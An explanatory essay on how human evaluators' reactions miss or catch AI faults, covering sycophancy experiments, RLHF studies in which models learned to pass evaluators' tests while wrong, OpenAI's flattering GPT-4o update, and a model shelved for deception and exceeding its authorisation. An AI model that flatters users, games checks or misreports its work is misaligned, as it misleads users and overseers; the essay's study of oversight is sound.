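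In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done. People whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes taken from the forum, and the effects were larger. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

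Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". An evaluator who felt the same way would give flattery a good score and see no reason to look further. People sometimes object to flattery, as OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update shows, but these participants were talking about themselves to a chatbot that took their side.

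The experiments have two limits. First, nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts, so some people who came to feel more justified may have been correct. This is less of a problem for the imagined disputes, which a crowd had already judged. Second, the researchers compared approval only with disapproval, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference in ratings may therefore partly reflect dislike of criticism. That would hardly be reassuring, because it would mean people were averse to the more useful reply.

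### Faults that look like quality

People miss other faults because the answer looks right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that the AI they were checking was usually but not always correct. In the larger of their two studies, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

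After their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. For some of them, a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent the mistake. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took every confirmed detail as support for the conclusion. A mistaken answer about contract law may contain several true statements about contracts, and a search will confirm those. If they're right, an evaluator who feels little unease at the start may feel even less after checking.

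The freelancers were right about 74% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Another ten people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers scored 73% on average. Two of these ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 of the others, but ten people are too few to show that working without the AI is better.

The other study shows how people can catch a plausible mistake. In it, 192 people questioned an older model in a chat before choosing an answer. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which the participant chose the right answer even though the model had originally given the wrong one. In 40 of them, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. In another 20, the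 model's arguments supported the right answer this time. Cross-examination works less well on a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other, so people may find fewer faults this way as models improve.

Length and references can also make a bad answer look good. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators from their own research team assess answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators tended to treat long, dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were good. One complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. The evaluators also rarely objected to misplaced material. For example, when a user wanted to see the cherry blossom in Japan but could travel only in mid-May, a chatbot listed festivals that would already be over and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossom would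 have gone.

The three evaluators also failed to report a fault that the researchers had set up on purpose, even though the evaluators knew the study was about AI errors. When asked about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education, Google's chatbot Gemini correctly said there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway.

Three people is a very small sample, and Oliveira and colleagues did not compare long and short versions of the same answer, so they can't say exactly how much length mattered. But their finding fits the behaviour of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. References are a reasonable sign of care when the writer had to read something to cite it. A chatbot can list references without reading anything, so they are a much less reliable sign in its answers, though they still feel like one.

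### How training on approval selects for inoffensive faults

If evaluators object to some faults and miss others, training on their approval will tend to remove the first group and keep the second. An invented example shows how this works. A model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, 20 are obviously wrong and 20 are wrong but plausible. Evaluators approve 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 70% of the plausible ones. The developer keeps only the approved answers and trains the model to produce more like them:

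| Kind of answer | Before | Approval rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Obviously wrong | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Wrong but plausible | 20 | 70% | 14 |

This improves the model. If its new answers follow the same proportions as the ones the developer kept, 77% will be correct, up from 60%, but 14 of every 16 mistakes will be plausible ones. The evaluators' hit rate will fall from 60% to about 38%, even though their judgement hasn't changed. A developer who sees fewer objections can therefore correctly conclude that the model has improved, but not that the evaluators still catch the same share of its mistakes.

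The example only covers removing answers that the model already gave. RLHF can also teach a model new ways to make mistakes convincing, because it rewards any change that raises the score. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this had happened in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program.

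After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, but hardly any more of the outputs were correct. To see what had happened to people's ability to catch mistakes, the researchers looked at questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. They used two different reward models for the story questions:

| Task | Hit rate before training | Hit rate after training |
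|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 59% | 35% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

The faults in the programs show how a model can adapt to the people checking it. The evaluators, ten students with programming experience, typically ran two or three simple tests on each program. Wen and colleagues imitated this during training by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests. The trained model wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed the tests the evaluators thought of, and these programs were harder to read.

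Part of this evidence has since become much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short during training that about 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score how persuasive an answer sounded but could not check whether it was correct. Since the answering model could seldom have found the truth anyway, it could learn little except how to sound convincing.

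Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two story experiments with the full stories, a newer model that could fit them, and a prompt that let the model reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human judgements. They also did not retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems too.

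They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strong the effect is in ordinary training. When a model can find the right answer and the reward model can check it, being right is a good way to win approval. The danger is greatest when neither is true, as with a question too hard for both the model and its evaluators. The broken experiment resembled that situation by accident, but its figures are a poor guide to how often such situations arise.

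### Aversion to the source

People can also object to an acceptable output because they believe an AI produced it. In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau retold one incident in many styles. Researchers asked 556 people to judge passages from the book and imitations by GPT-4 with no labels, correct labels or false labels. The labels biased people by 13.7 percentage points towards text they believed a human had written. Participants praised or criticised the same features depending on who they thought the author was. Thirteen AI models given the same task showed a bias of 34.3 points, so replacing the people with AI judges would have increased the bias.

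The bias is hard to remove. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments from March 2023 to June 2024 in which 27,000 people read creative writing by ChatGPT. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the drop. In one experiment, much of the drop seemed to come from readers' belief that less effort had gone into the writing.

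Whether marking a text down because a machine wrote it is a false alarm depends on what the reader is judging. A poem about grief may mean more to someone who thinks the poet has lost a loved one, and it isn't a mistake to care about that. But it is a mistake to let that affect a judgment of how well the poem is written, since the words are the same. An evaluator checking a medical answer for accuracy has even less reason to mark it down for being written by a machine.

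Aversion to AI as a source is less of a problem for preference labels, because the evaluator knows that both answers come from an AI. If that knowledge lowers their opinion of both answers equally, their preference doesn't change. The aversion matters more when people judge a single output, such as by clicking thumbs-down, or when they join a public complaint.

The label can also have the opposite effect. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no label, and rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. In fact, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

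| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

People were no harsher on comments labelled as AI than on unlabelled ones, and they rated the sound comments about equally whatever the label, so the AI label caused no false alarms here. The human label made people more lenient towards bad reasoning, so they missed more faults. People who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less carefully. The labels hardly affected three AI models given the same comments, though labels did affect the models that judged Queneau's style.

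In at least five of the 16 experiments on creative writing, some readers saw the text credited to a poet or an earlier participant, and others saw it credited to ChatGPT. A gap between the two groups' evaluations could arise because the AI label lowered them, the human label raised them, or both. Only a comparison with readers who saw no label could show which of these happened. A penalty for the AI label would lead people overseeing AI to raise false alarms about its outputs, while a bonus for the human label would mainly be a problem when someone passes off an AI's work as a person's.

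Suspicion of AI doesn't necessarily protect people. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but its flattery convinced them that they were in the right as much as it convinced the other group. General distrust of a source lowers the ratings of everything it produces, and may do little to help people notice which outputs are bad.

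Some people object to AI on moral grounds, whatever it produces. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a summary of a paper on 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The headlines treated AI as a moral issue at least as much as they did vaccines or genetically modified food, and this moral framing rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. According to *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, most people in representative samples of Americans did not oppose using AI, but most opponents said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial.

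The researchers take this as a sign that the opposition comes from moral intuition, but the answers alone don't show that. Someone may have concluded, after much thought, that training a model on artists' work without their consent is wrong, and a benefit to other people would not change that conclusion. Kass's deepest objection to cloning also didn't depend on how the children turned out. Oldemburgo de Mello, who led the research, accepts that a moral objection to AI of this kind could be reasonable, but questions whether it is.

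More important for oversight, people's attitudes to AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions were closely related and best explained by a single underlying attitude to AI. In a later task that involved grading, people with stronger moral objections used AI less, even when using it would have benefited them. If such a person reacts against a particular answer, the reaction may reflect their view of AI more than the answer itself. If so, it is poor evidence that the answer contains a fault, even if their objection to AI is entirely reasonable. The surveys covered kinds of AI rather than individual outputs, so they don't show how often this happens when people who oppose AI work as evaluators.

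### Whose aversion is counted?

Evaluators can react very differently to the same output, and a developer who averages their ratings may never find out. In Oliveira and colleagues' study, all three evaluators rated the relevance of an answer about travelling to a meeting on a scale of 1 to 5. One gave it the lowest score because it contained no train timetable. Another noticed that both the timetable and the costs were missing but gave it a middling score, and the third gave it the highest score without comment. The average is 3, the same as if all three had given it a middling score.

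Groups of evaluators can also differ systematically. Ghafouri and colleagues found that their more consistent annotators judged harm more strictly than the less consistent ones. The researchers grouped annotators by their answers, so the comparison doesn't test whether judgments differ by age, sex, politics or culture. It also doesn't show which group was right.

A minority can be right because its members know something the others don't. For example, ten people might rate the harmfulness of a chatbot's advice about combining two medicines. Nine see nothing unusual and give it 10 out of 100. The tenth, a pharmacist, knows the combination is dangerous and gives it 95. The average is 18.5 and the median is 10, so the advice would fall below any plausible threshold for flagging it. Such knowledge can also come from personal experience. People who have often been the target of a coded insult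 may recognise it at once in an answer that looks harmless to everyone else.

The same thing can happen with preference labels. Suppose that 20 of 100 evaluators know that answer A is dangerous, and all of them choose answer B. The other 80 find A easier to read and choose it 75% of the time. A then wins 60 of the 100 comparisons, which gives it a reward about 0.4 higher than B's under the Bradley-Terry formula. Training will make the dangerous answer more likely, because each evaluator's choice counts equally, however alarmed they were.

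Letting any single objection block an output would avoid this, but it would also block many acceptable outputs. If ten evaluators each independently object to 5% of acceptable outputs, about 40% of acceptable outputs will draw at least one objection. The 95 for the advice about medicines could also come from someone who thinks no chatbot should discuss medicine. That rating would look the same as the pharmacist's, so the developer would have to ask for their reasons to tell the two apart.

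A more varied panel also does little to catch a fault that appeals to nearly everyone. Cheng and colleagues found that people's ratings of the chatbots varied with their gender, agreeableness and AI use. But they found no trait that reliably changed how much flattery raised those ratings, so they identified no group whose objections could have alerted a developer to the problem.

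## What happened when people felt that a model was wrong?

In April 2025, OpenAI was choosing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and some of its expert testers disliked the flattering version that it later chose and released. That August, users disliked GPT-5, and outsiders were appalled by Meta's internal rules for chatbots. Each of these reactions can be compared with the other evidence and with what happened next.

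### OpenAI's flattering update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and compared how some users responded to each in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

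Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a vibe check. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and praised the user too readily.

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the fault. OpenAI wrote in its review that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, though some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. By the employees' account, at least some testers had identified the sycophancy, so the company overruled a specific concern as well as a feeling.

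The other evidence favoured a launch. OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The A/B test counted thumbs-up votes, which OpenAI had already used to train the update, so users' approval in the test mainly showed that the training had worked.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were quick reactions too, and they helped make the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes that the new reward based on these ratings weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, though it thinks other changes may also have contributed. So the company was weighing the feelings of a few experts against data that also came from feelings, those of many users.

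Users may have been badly placed to notice sycophancy. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks it probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. People in an A/B test do both. The expert testers also wrote prompts, but their job was to judge the model's tone, and they presumably had less pride at stake.

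OpenAI launched HH because the users who tried it had liked it. VentureBeat reported that complaints began right away, including from Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's chief executive. One user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The user had no hopes for the cafe that flattery could appeal to. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday as a stopgap before withdrawing it.

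OpenAI later called the launch a mistake and concluded that the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important". The testers were right by the company's own standard, since its published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The outcry doesn't prove that most users were worse off, because the people who complained were the most vocal ones. Lambert raises the possibility that HH was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

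The public outcry then ended too early. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from March, but GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged had been too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. These people were delighted, so counting complaints would have missed them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't show how much of the harm came from flattery, but they do show that the end of the outcry didn't mean ChatGPT was safe.

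### A promise to block launches

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on "qualitative signals" even when metrics such as A/B tests looked good. The second promise is the important one for gut reactions because it covers the situation the company had just mishandled.

The closest public case by December 2026 seems to be GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release that October but cancelled. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the cancellation to safety concerns researchers raised during internal testing. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond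 what people had asked of it without checking back.

The stated grounds for cancelling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra were test results, not researchers' unease. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI had therefore kept part of its promise. In 2025 it had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, and now poor results on such tests stopped a release. In August 2026 OpenAI also paused parts of its work on an earlier Astra model, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) links to concerns about cyberattacks. Neither decision shows what OpenAI would do if the tests looked good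 and only the testers were worried.

OpenAI may have kept the rest of the promise in private. If testers dislike one of many candidate versions and the company drops it, the company has nothing to announce. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but he wanted independent oversight of such decisions and a way to find out how the company had made this one. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether, or how often, a company acts on a hunch.

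### The backlash against GPT-5

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Complaints filled ChatGPT's main Reddit forum almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some people had lost a model their work depended on, and others felt bereaved. One person wrote, in a post that got 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

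Part of the reaction was due to a real fault. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT began using an automatic switch to decide which model should answer each question, and the switch was broken for much of the first day. Willison (2025) reproduces Altman's admission that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, describes the switch as central to the reaction. Users who felt on launch day that the new model was stupid may well have been right, although the fault was in the choice of model and OpenAI soon fixed it.

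Another part of the reaction was about how OpenAI made the change. Altman called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on. That is a good reason to be angry with the company, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5 gave bad answers.

The hardest complaint to assess is that GPT-5 was cold. OpenAI had made it less sycophantic, and there is outside evidence that it was safer. When Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models, GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. A lab at MIT found it much improved in conversations that imitated mental health crises, though it still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly. Altman suggested that GPT-4o's sycophantic tone might be one reason for people's attachment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*. Since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering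 replies more highly, users may well have experienced less flattery as a decline in quality.

But a reply can be warm without being flattering. A friend can kindly say that a business plan won't work, and someone who misses that kindness isn't asking to be deceived. A few days before GPT-5's release, about 200 people gathered in San Francisco for a mock funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had just retired, and some lamented the loss of its voice. People can evidently grow attached to a model that isn't known for a scandal over flattery. OpenAI took roughly the same view of warmth and flattery. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT users revolt over GPT-5 release* reported that the company planned to make GPT-5 warmer without bringing back GPT-4o's sycophancy.

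Some people may have disliked the new model only because they weren't used to it. If that were the whole explanation, the dislike should have faded over a few weeks. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. This suggests that unfamiliarity wasn't the only cause, but Turley was also worried about competitors, and users can leave for many reasons.

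The number of complaints is a poor measure of how common the aversion was. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so 10,000 upvotes amounted to one for every 70,000 users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 1.2 million of 800 million users, enough to fill a forum with complaints even if nearly everyone else was content.

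Altman relented within about a day and said that paying users could keep GPT-4o. By the autumn, customers could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". OpenAI had not delayed a launch in April when expert testers felt uneasy, but it quickly brought back an old model when users did in August. The users had not made a better case that anything was wrong with the answers, but they were customers and could leave.

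### Meta's rules for chatbots

Some insiders at OpenAI had felt uneasy before outsiders did, but insiders at Meta had approved rules that outsiders found repellent. *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* (Horwitz, 2025) revealed the contents of Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that defined which behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots.

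The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reports that the rules also let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or invent a disease for a living member of the British royal family if it added that the story was untrue. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

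Willison (2025) reacted with "This is grim" in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*. Hawley (2025), a US senator, demanded that Meta preserve its records and hand over documents. Another senator, Markey, found it "inexplicable" that such a rule had ever existed, and pointed out that the chief ethicist had reportedly approved it.

The outsiders had good grounds for their reaction to the rules about children. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company should never have allowed such conversations and that the examples contradicted its own policies. Meta had removed these passages after Reuters sent it questions, before the story appeared and drew public criticism. The reaction also passes Midgley's test, because people can explain their objection without appealing to repugnance, since adults who talk to children in this way may be grooming them for abuse.

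It is much less clear what the insiders felt, because they could have approved the document for several reasons. It was long, and some reviewers may never have read the worst examples. The document also stated that its standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" behaviour, so reviewers may have been asking what Meta could defend rather than what was good. Others may have had misgivings and kept quiet, like the managers Gigerenzer studied. Repeated exposure to this kind of material may also have dulled their reactions, but the reporting contains no evidence of this.

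The format of the rules may also have played a part. The suggested response to a request for a picture of Taylor Swift topless, covering her breasts with her hands, was a picture of her holding an enormous fish. People who draw lines like this all day are likely to compare each example with the slightly worse one next to it, and a flirtatious reply to a child can look mild beside an explicit one. Outsiders saw the same reply on its own and judged it by how anyone ought to speak to a child.

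Rules like these can also hide contractors' aversion from the company that wrote them. A contractor who recoiled from a reply that the rules classed as acceptable would still have had to label it acceptable. A manager reading the labels later would have seen agreement and no sign of distress.

Outsiders saw only the examples that journalists chose from the 200 pages as the most shocking, so their outrage isn't evidence about the other rules. The outrage also had a limited effect on the rules. Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company would not release the new version.

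### The hunches that nobody recorded

The GPT-4o update shows that testers' unease can be informative even after a model has done well in tests, because the tests had missed a fault that at least some testers were reacting to. Neither this case nor any collection of similar stories can show how often such unease is right.

Public reviews of bad launches can't show how often testers' hunches are right, because nobody publishes a review of a successful update that a tester disliked. Suppose a company launches 100 updates, of which 10 are bad, and publishes a review of each bad one. Its testers felt uneasy about 6 of the bad updates, and the reviews mention this. If the testers also felt uneasy about 5 of the 90 good updates, 6 of their 11 hunches were right, or 55%. If they felt uneasy about 60 of the good updates, only 6 of their 66 hunches were right, or 9%, which is slightly worse than the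 10% expected from picking updates at random. The public reviews would be identical in both cases.

There are probably many such hunches. Lambert writes that models that feel weird are common in AI development, and that it can be very hard to work out what is off about them. Testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. He thinks this is partly why researchers prefer what they can measure. He also quotes Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. Bezos may be right, but people are more likely to remember an anecdote that exposed a flaw in the data than one that turned out to mean nothing.

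Even the hit rate, which is six out of ten in the example, could be calculated from published failures only if every failure led to a review and every review recorded whether testers had felt uneasy beforehand. The March version of GPT-4o was also too sycophantic, but it caused no comparable outcry, and its fault became widely known mainly because the next version was worse. After a failure, people also look back for signs that they had doubts, and they may remember a vague dislike of a model's style as a warning. OpenAI published its review a week after the launch, and some employees described their doubts to reporters months later. Messages in the Slack channel would be better evidence, because they would date from before the launch.

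A company that acts on a hunch can also prevent the events that would have shown the hunch was right. If OpenAI had withheld HH in April 2025, there would have been no outcry and no review. The company would have given up an update that scored well and that users liked, with little evidence to support the testers' feeling that something was slightly off.

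## How do repetition and rarity change people's reactions?

Psychologists have tested whether repetition dulls moral reactions, as it may have done with Meta's reviewers. They have also studied how people's judgement of something changes when bad cases around it become rarer or more common.

### Habituation, fatigue and learning

Suppose an evaluator winces at the first chatbot reply that mocks a user's spelling and barely notices the fiftieth. She may have habituated, meaning her response has weakened with repeated exposure. She may be tired after five hours of work. Or she may have learned something, for example that these users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

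When an evaluator stops wincing at mocking replies, showing her different material helps to separate fatigue from habituation. If she is tired, she will also react weakly to a reply that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, whereas habituation to mockery should leave that reaction mostly intact. A night's rest is less informative, because people recover from fatigue and partly from habituation too. New information can help to separate learning from habituation, because only learning depends on a belief. If she stopped wincing because she thought the users had asked for mockery, she should start again when she finds out that they hadn't.

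### The moral repetition effect

In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reported seven experiments with 3,301 participants. People read descriptions of wrongdoings and later judged them alongside new ones. They rated the familiar wrongdoings as less unethical and less deserving of punishment, whether these involved business misconduct, sharing fake news or everyday bad behaviour. Repetition also weakened the negative feelings the descriptions aroused, and people with weaker feelings judged less harshly.

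When Effron told people to base their judgements on reason rather than emotion, the effect disappeared. This fits the idea that people judge less harshly because their feelings weaken, though the instruction may also have made them answer more carefully overall. It may not be a good remedy for AI oversight, because an evaluator who sets her feelings aside may judge more steadily but also loses the reaction that might have alerted her to a fault she can't yet explain.

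In these experiments, people judged the behaviour only minutes after reading about it. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested the effect in daily life. They texted five headlines a day to 607 Americans for 15 days and paid them to reply with how interesting each one was. Some described corporate wrongdoing that had never happened, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby. On day 16, people rated how unethical the behaviour was, from 0 to 100, in eight of these false headlines they had received and eight they had not. The average rating was 79.4 for the repeated headlines and 80.9 for the new ones.

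That is a very small difference. Suppose an evaluator's ratings of one kind of output have a standard deviation of 30, and she objects to anything she rates above 75. If her average rating fell from 80.9 to 79.4, the share she objected to would fall from about 58% to 56%.

The effect grew with the number of viewings, but more and more slowly. Some headlines appeared twice in all, counting the final survey, and others four, eight or 16 times. Pillai and colleagues found that the ratings roughly followed a logarithmic curve, where *n* is the number of viewings:

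$$\text{rating} \approx 80.8 - 0.80 \ln(n)$$

Each time the number of viewings doubles, the rating falls by about 0.55 points, so going from one viewing to two has the same effect as going from eight to 16. Sixteen viewings lower the rating by 2.2 points. If the pattern continued, a thousand would lower it by 5.5, but nobody tested more than 16. An earlier experiment by Effron found no further softening between the second viewing and the sixth, perhaps because the change was too small to detect.

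Habituation may not be the whole explanation. People also rated the repeated wrongdoings as less unusual, perhaps because they mistook familiarity with a story for a sign that such things happen often. That is closer to learning than to habituation, although what they learned was wrong. In a statistical breakdown, weaker anger accounted for about 1.0 points of the drop and lower unusualness for about 0.25. The breakdown can't prove that anger weakened first, since someone who has decided that an act is less bad may then report less anger about it. People were slightly less bothered by the repeated wrongdoings even though repetition made the false headlines more believable, raising their average truth rating from 47 to 51.

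Effron and Raj (2019), in *Misinformation and Morality*, found that people thought it less unethical to publish or share a fake headline if they had seen it before. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025) replicated this in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*.

### Desensitisation against infamy

When people hear about a scandal from many sources, they learn that others are upset about it. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, proposed that learning this makes people condemn an act more, while repetition dulls their feelings and makes them condemn it less. They ran five experiments with 3,939 people, in which each repetition of a corporate wrongdoing came from a different news outlet or individual. In one experiment, they also told people that each repeated wrongdoing had drawn over a million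 negative reactions. Repetition still dulled people's feelings but no longer softened their judgements, which suggests that the two effects cancelled out.

Without the million reactions, repetition usually softened judgements a little. The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* gives figures for two further experiments, which can be set beside the earlier ones. The last column, *d<sub>z</sub>*, is the average change within a person divided by how much that change varies between people:

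| Experiment | People | Drop in rating (out of 100) | *d<sub>z</sub>* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effron, two laboratory experiments | 1,261 | about 3 | 0.25 |
| Pillai and colleagues, text messages | 607 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| Supplement, different news outlets | 1,003 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| Supplement, different social media users | 807 | 3.1 | 0.15 |

A *d<sub>z</sub>* of 0.12 means that roughly 55% of people would be more lenient towards wrongdoings they had already encountered, compared with 50% if repetition made no difference. The infamy account predicts a smaller drop when the repetitions come from different sources. The drop was smaller across the newer experiments than in Effron's laboratory, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and in the experiment with social media users the drop was as large as before.

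In the same experiment, some participants had to imagine that their friends, colleagues or followers would see their ratings. The researchers expected this to reduce the effect, but those participants' ratings fell by 3.9 points, compared with 2.3 among participants who thought their answers were private. An imagined audience is a weak test of accountability, but the result gives no reason to think that evaluators would resist the effect of repetition better if they knew someone was watching.

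Seeing the same fault over and over dulls people's reactions to it, but during a public outcry they also hear that others are appalled. An evaluator who works alone and sees the fault a hundred times doesn't hear this. This may be one reason outsiders can stay angry about something that insiders have stopped noticing, although nobody has tested the idea on people who judge AI.

### Cadavers and security warnings

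All these experiments repeated the same wrongdoing, often in the same words, whereas an evaluator sees many different instances of flattery. Pillai and colleagues expect people to become desensitised to a wrongdoing even when the descriptions vary, but they had not tested this. It therefore matters how far habituation spreads from one instance to another.

In *Hedonic "Adaptation"* (2008), the psychologist Paul Rozin measured medical students' disgust before and after a few months of dissecting a cadaver. They became less disgusted by death and by damage to the body, but other kinds of disgust did not change significantly. They also became more comfortable with the idea of touching a cold dead body, but not one that was still warm. The students, like the trainee surgeon in McConnell and Kennett's example, had also learned things in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't isolate habituation.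 But learning that dead bodies are harmless should have made them more comfortable with touching warm ones too.

If evaluators habituate this narrowly, one who has got used to insults may still be as alarmed as ever by dangerous medical advice. That is reassuring, but it also means a manager couldn't detect the evaluator's habituation to insults by checking whether she still reacts to other shocking things.

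Anthony Vance and colleagues measured habituation more directly in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They showed people computer security warnings over a five-day working week while scanning their brains and tracking their eyes. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and partly recovered between days, but it declined much less when the warnings kept changing in appearance. Fatigue can't easily explain that difference, because it would affect attention to both kinds of warning.

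In a separate field experiment, Vance and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw warnings about what each app could access. People heeded the warnings less over time, though the decline was slower among those whose warnings changed in appearance. Paying less attention to a warning doesn't mean feeling less averse to the risk or approving of it, but people who have stopped reading warnings can't be alarmed by their contents.

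### Missing rare faults

Rarity changes people's reactions even without habituation. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people searched simulated luggage X-rays for guns and knives. They missed a far larger share of the weapons when 2% of the bags contained one than when 50% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), rarity alone can raise the share of missed targets from 10% to 30 or 40%.

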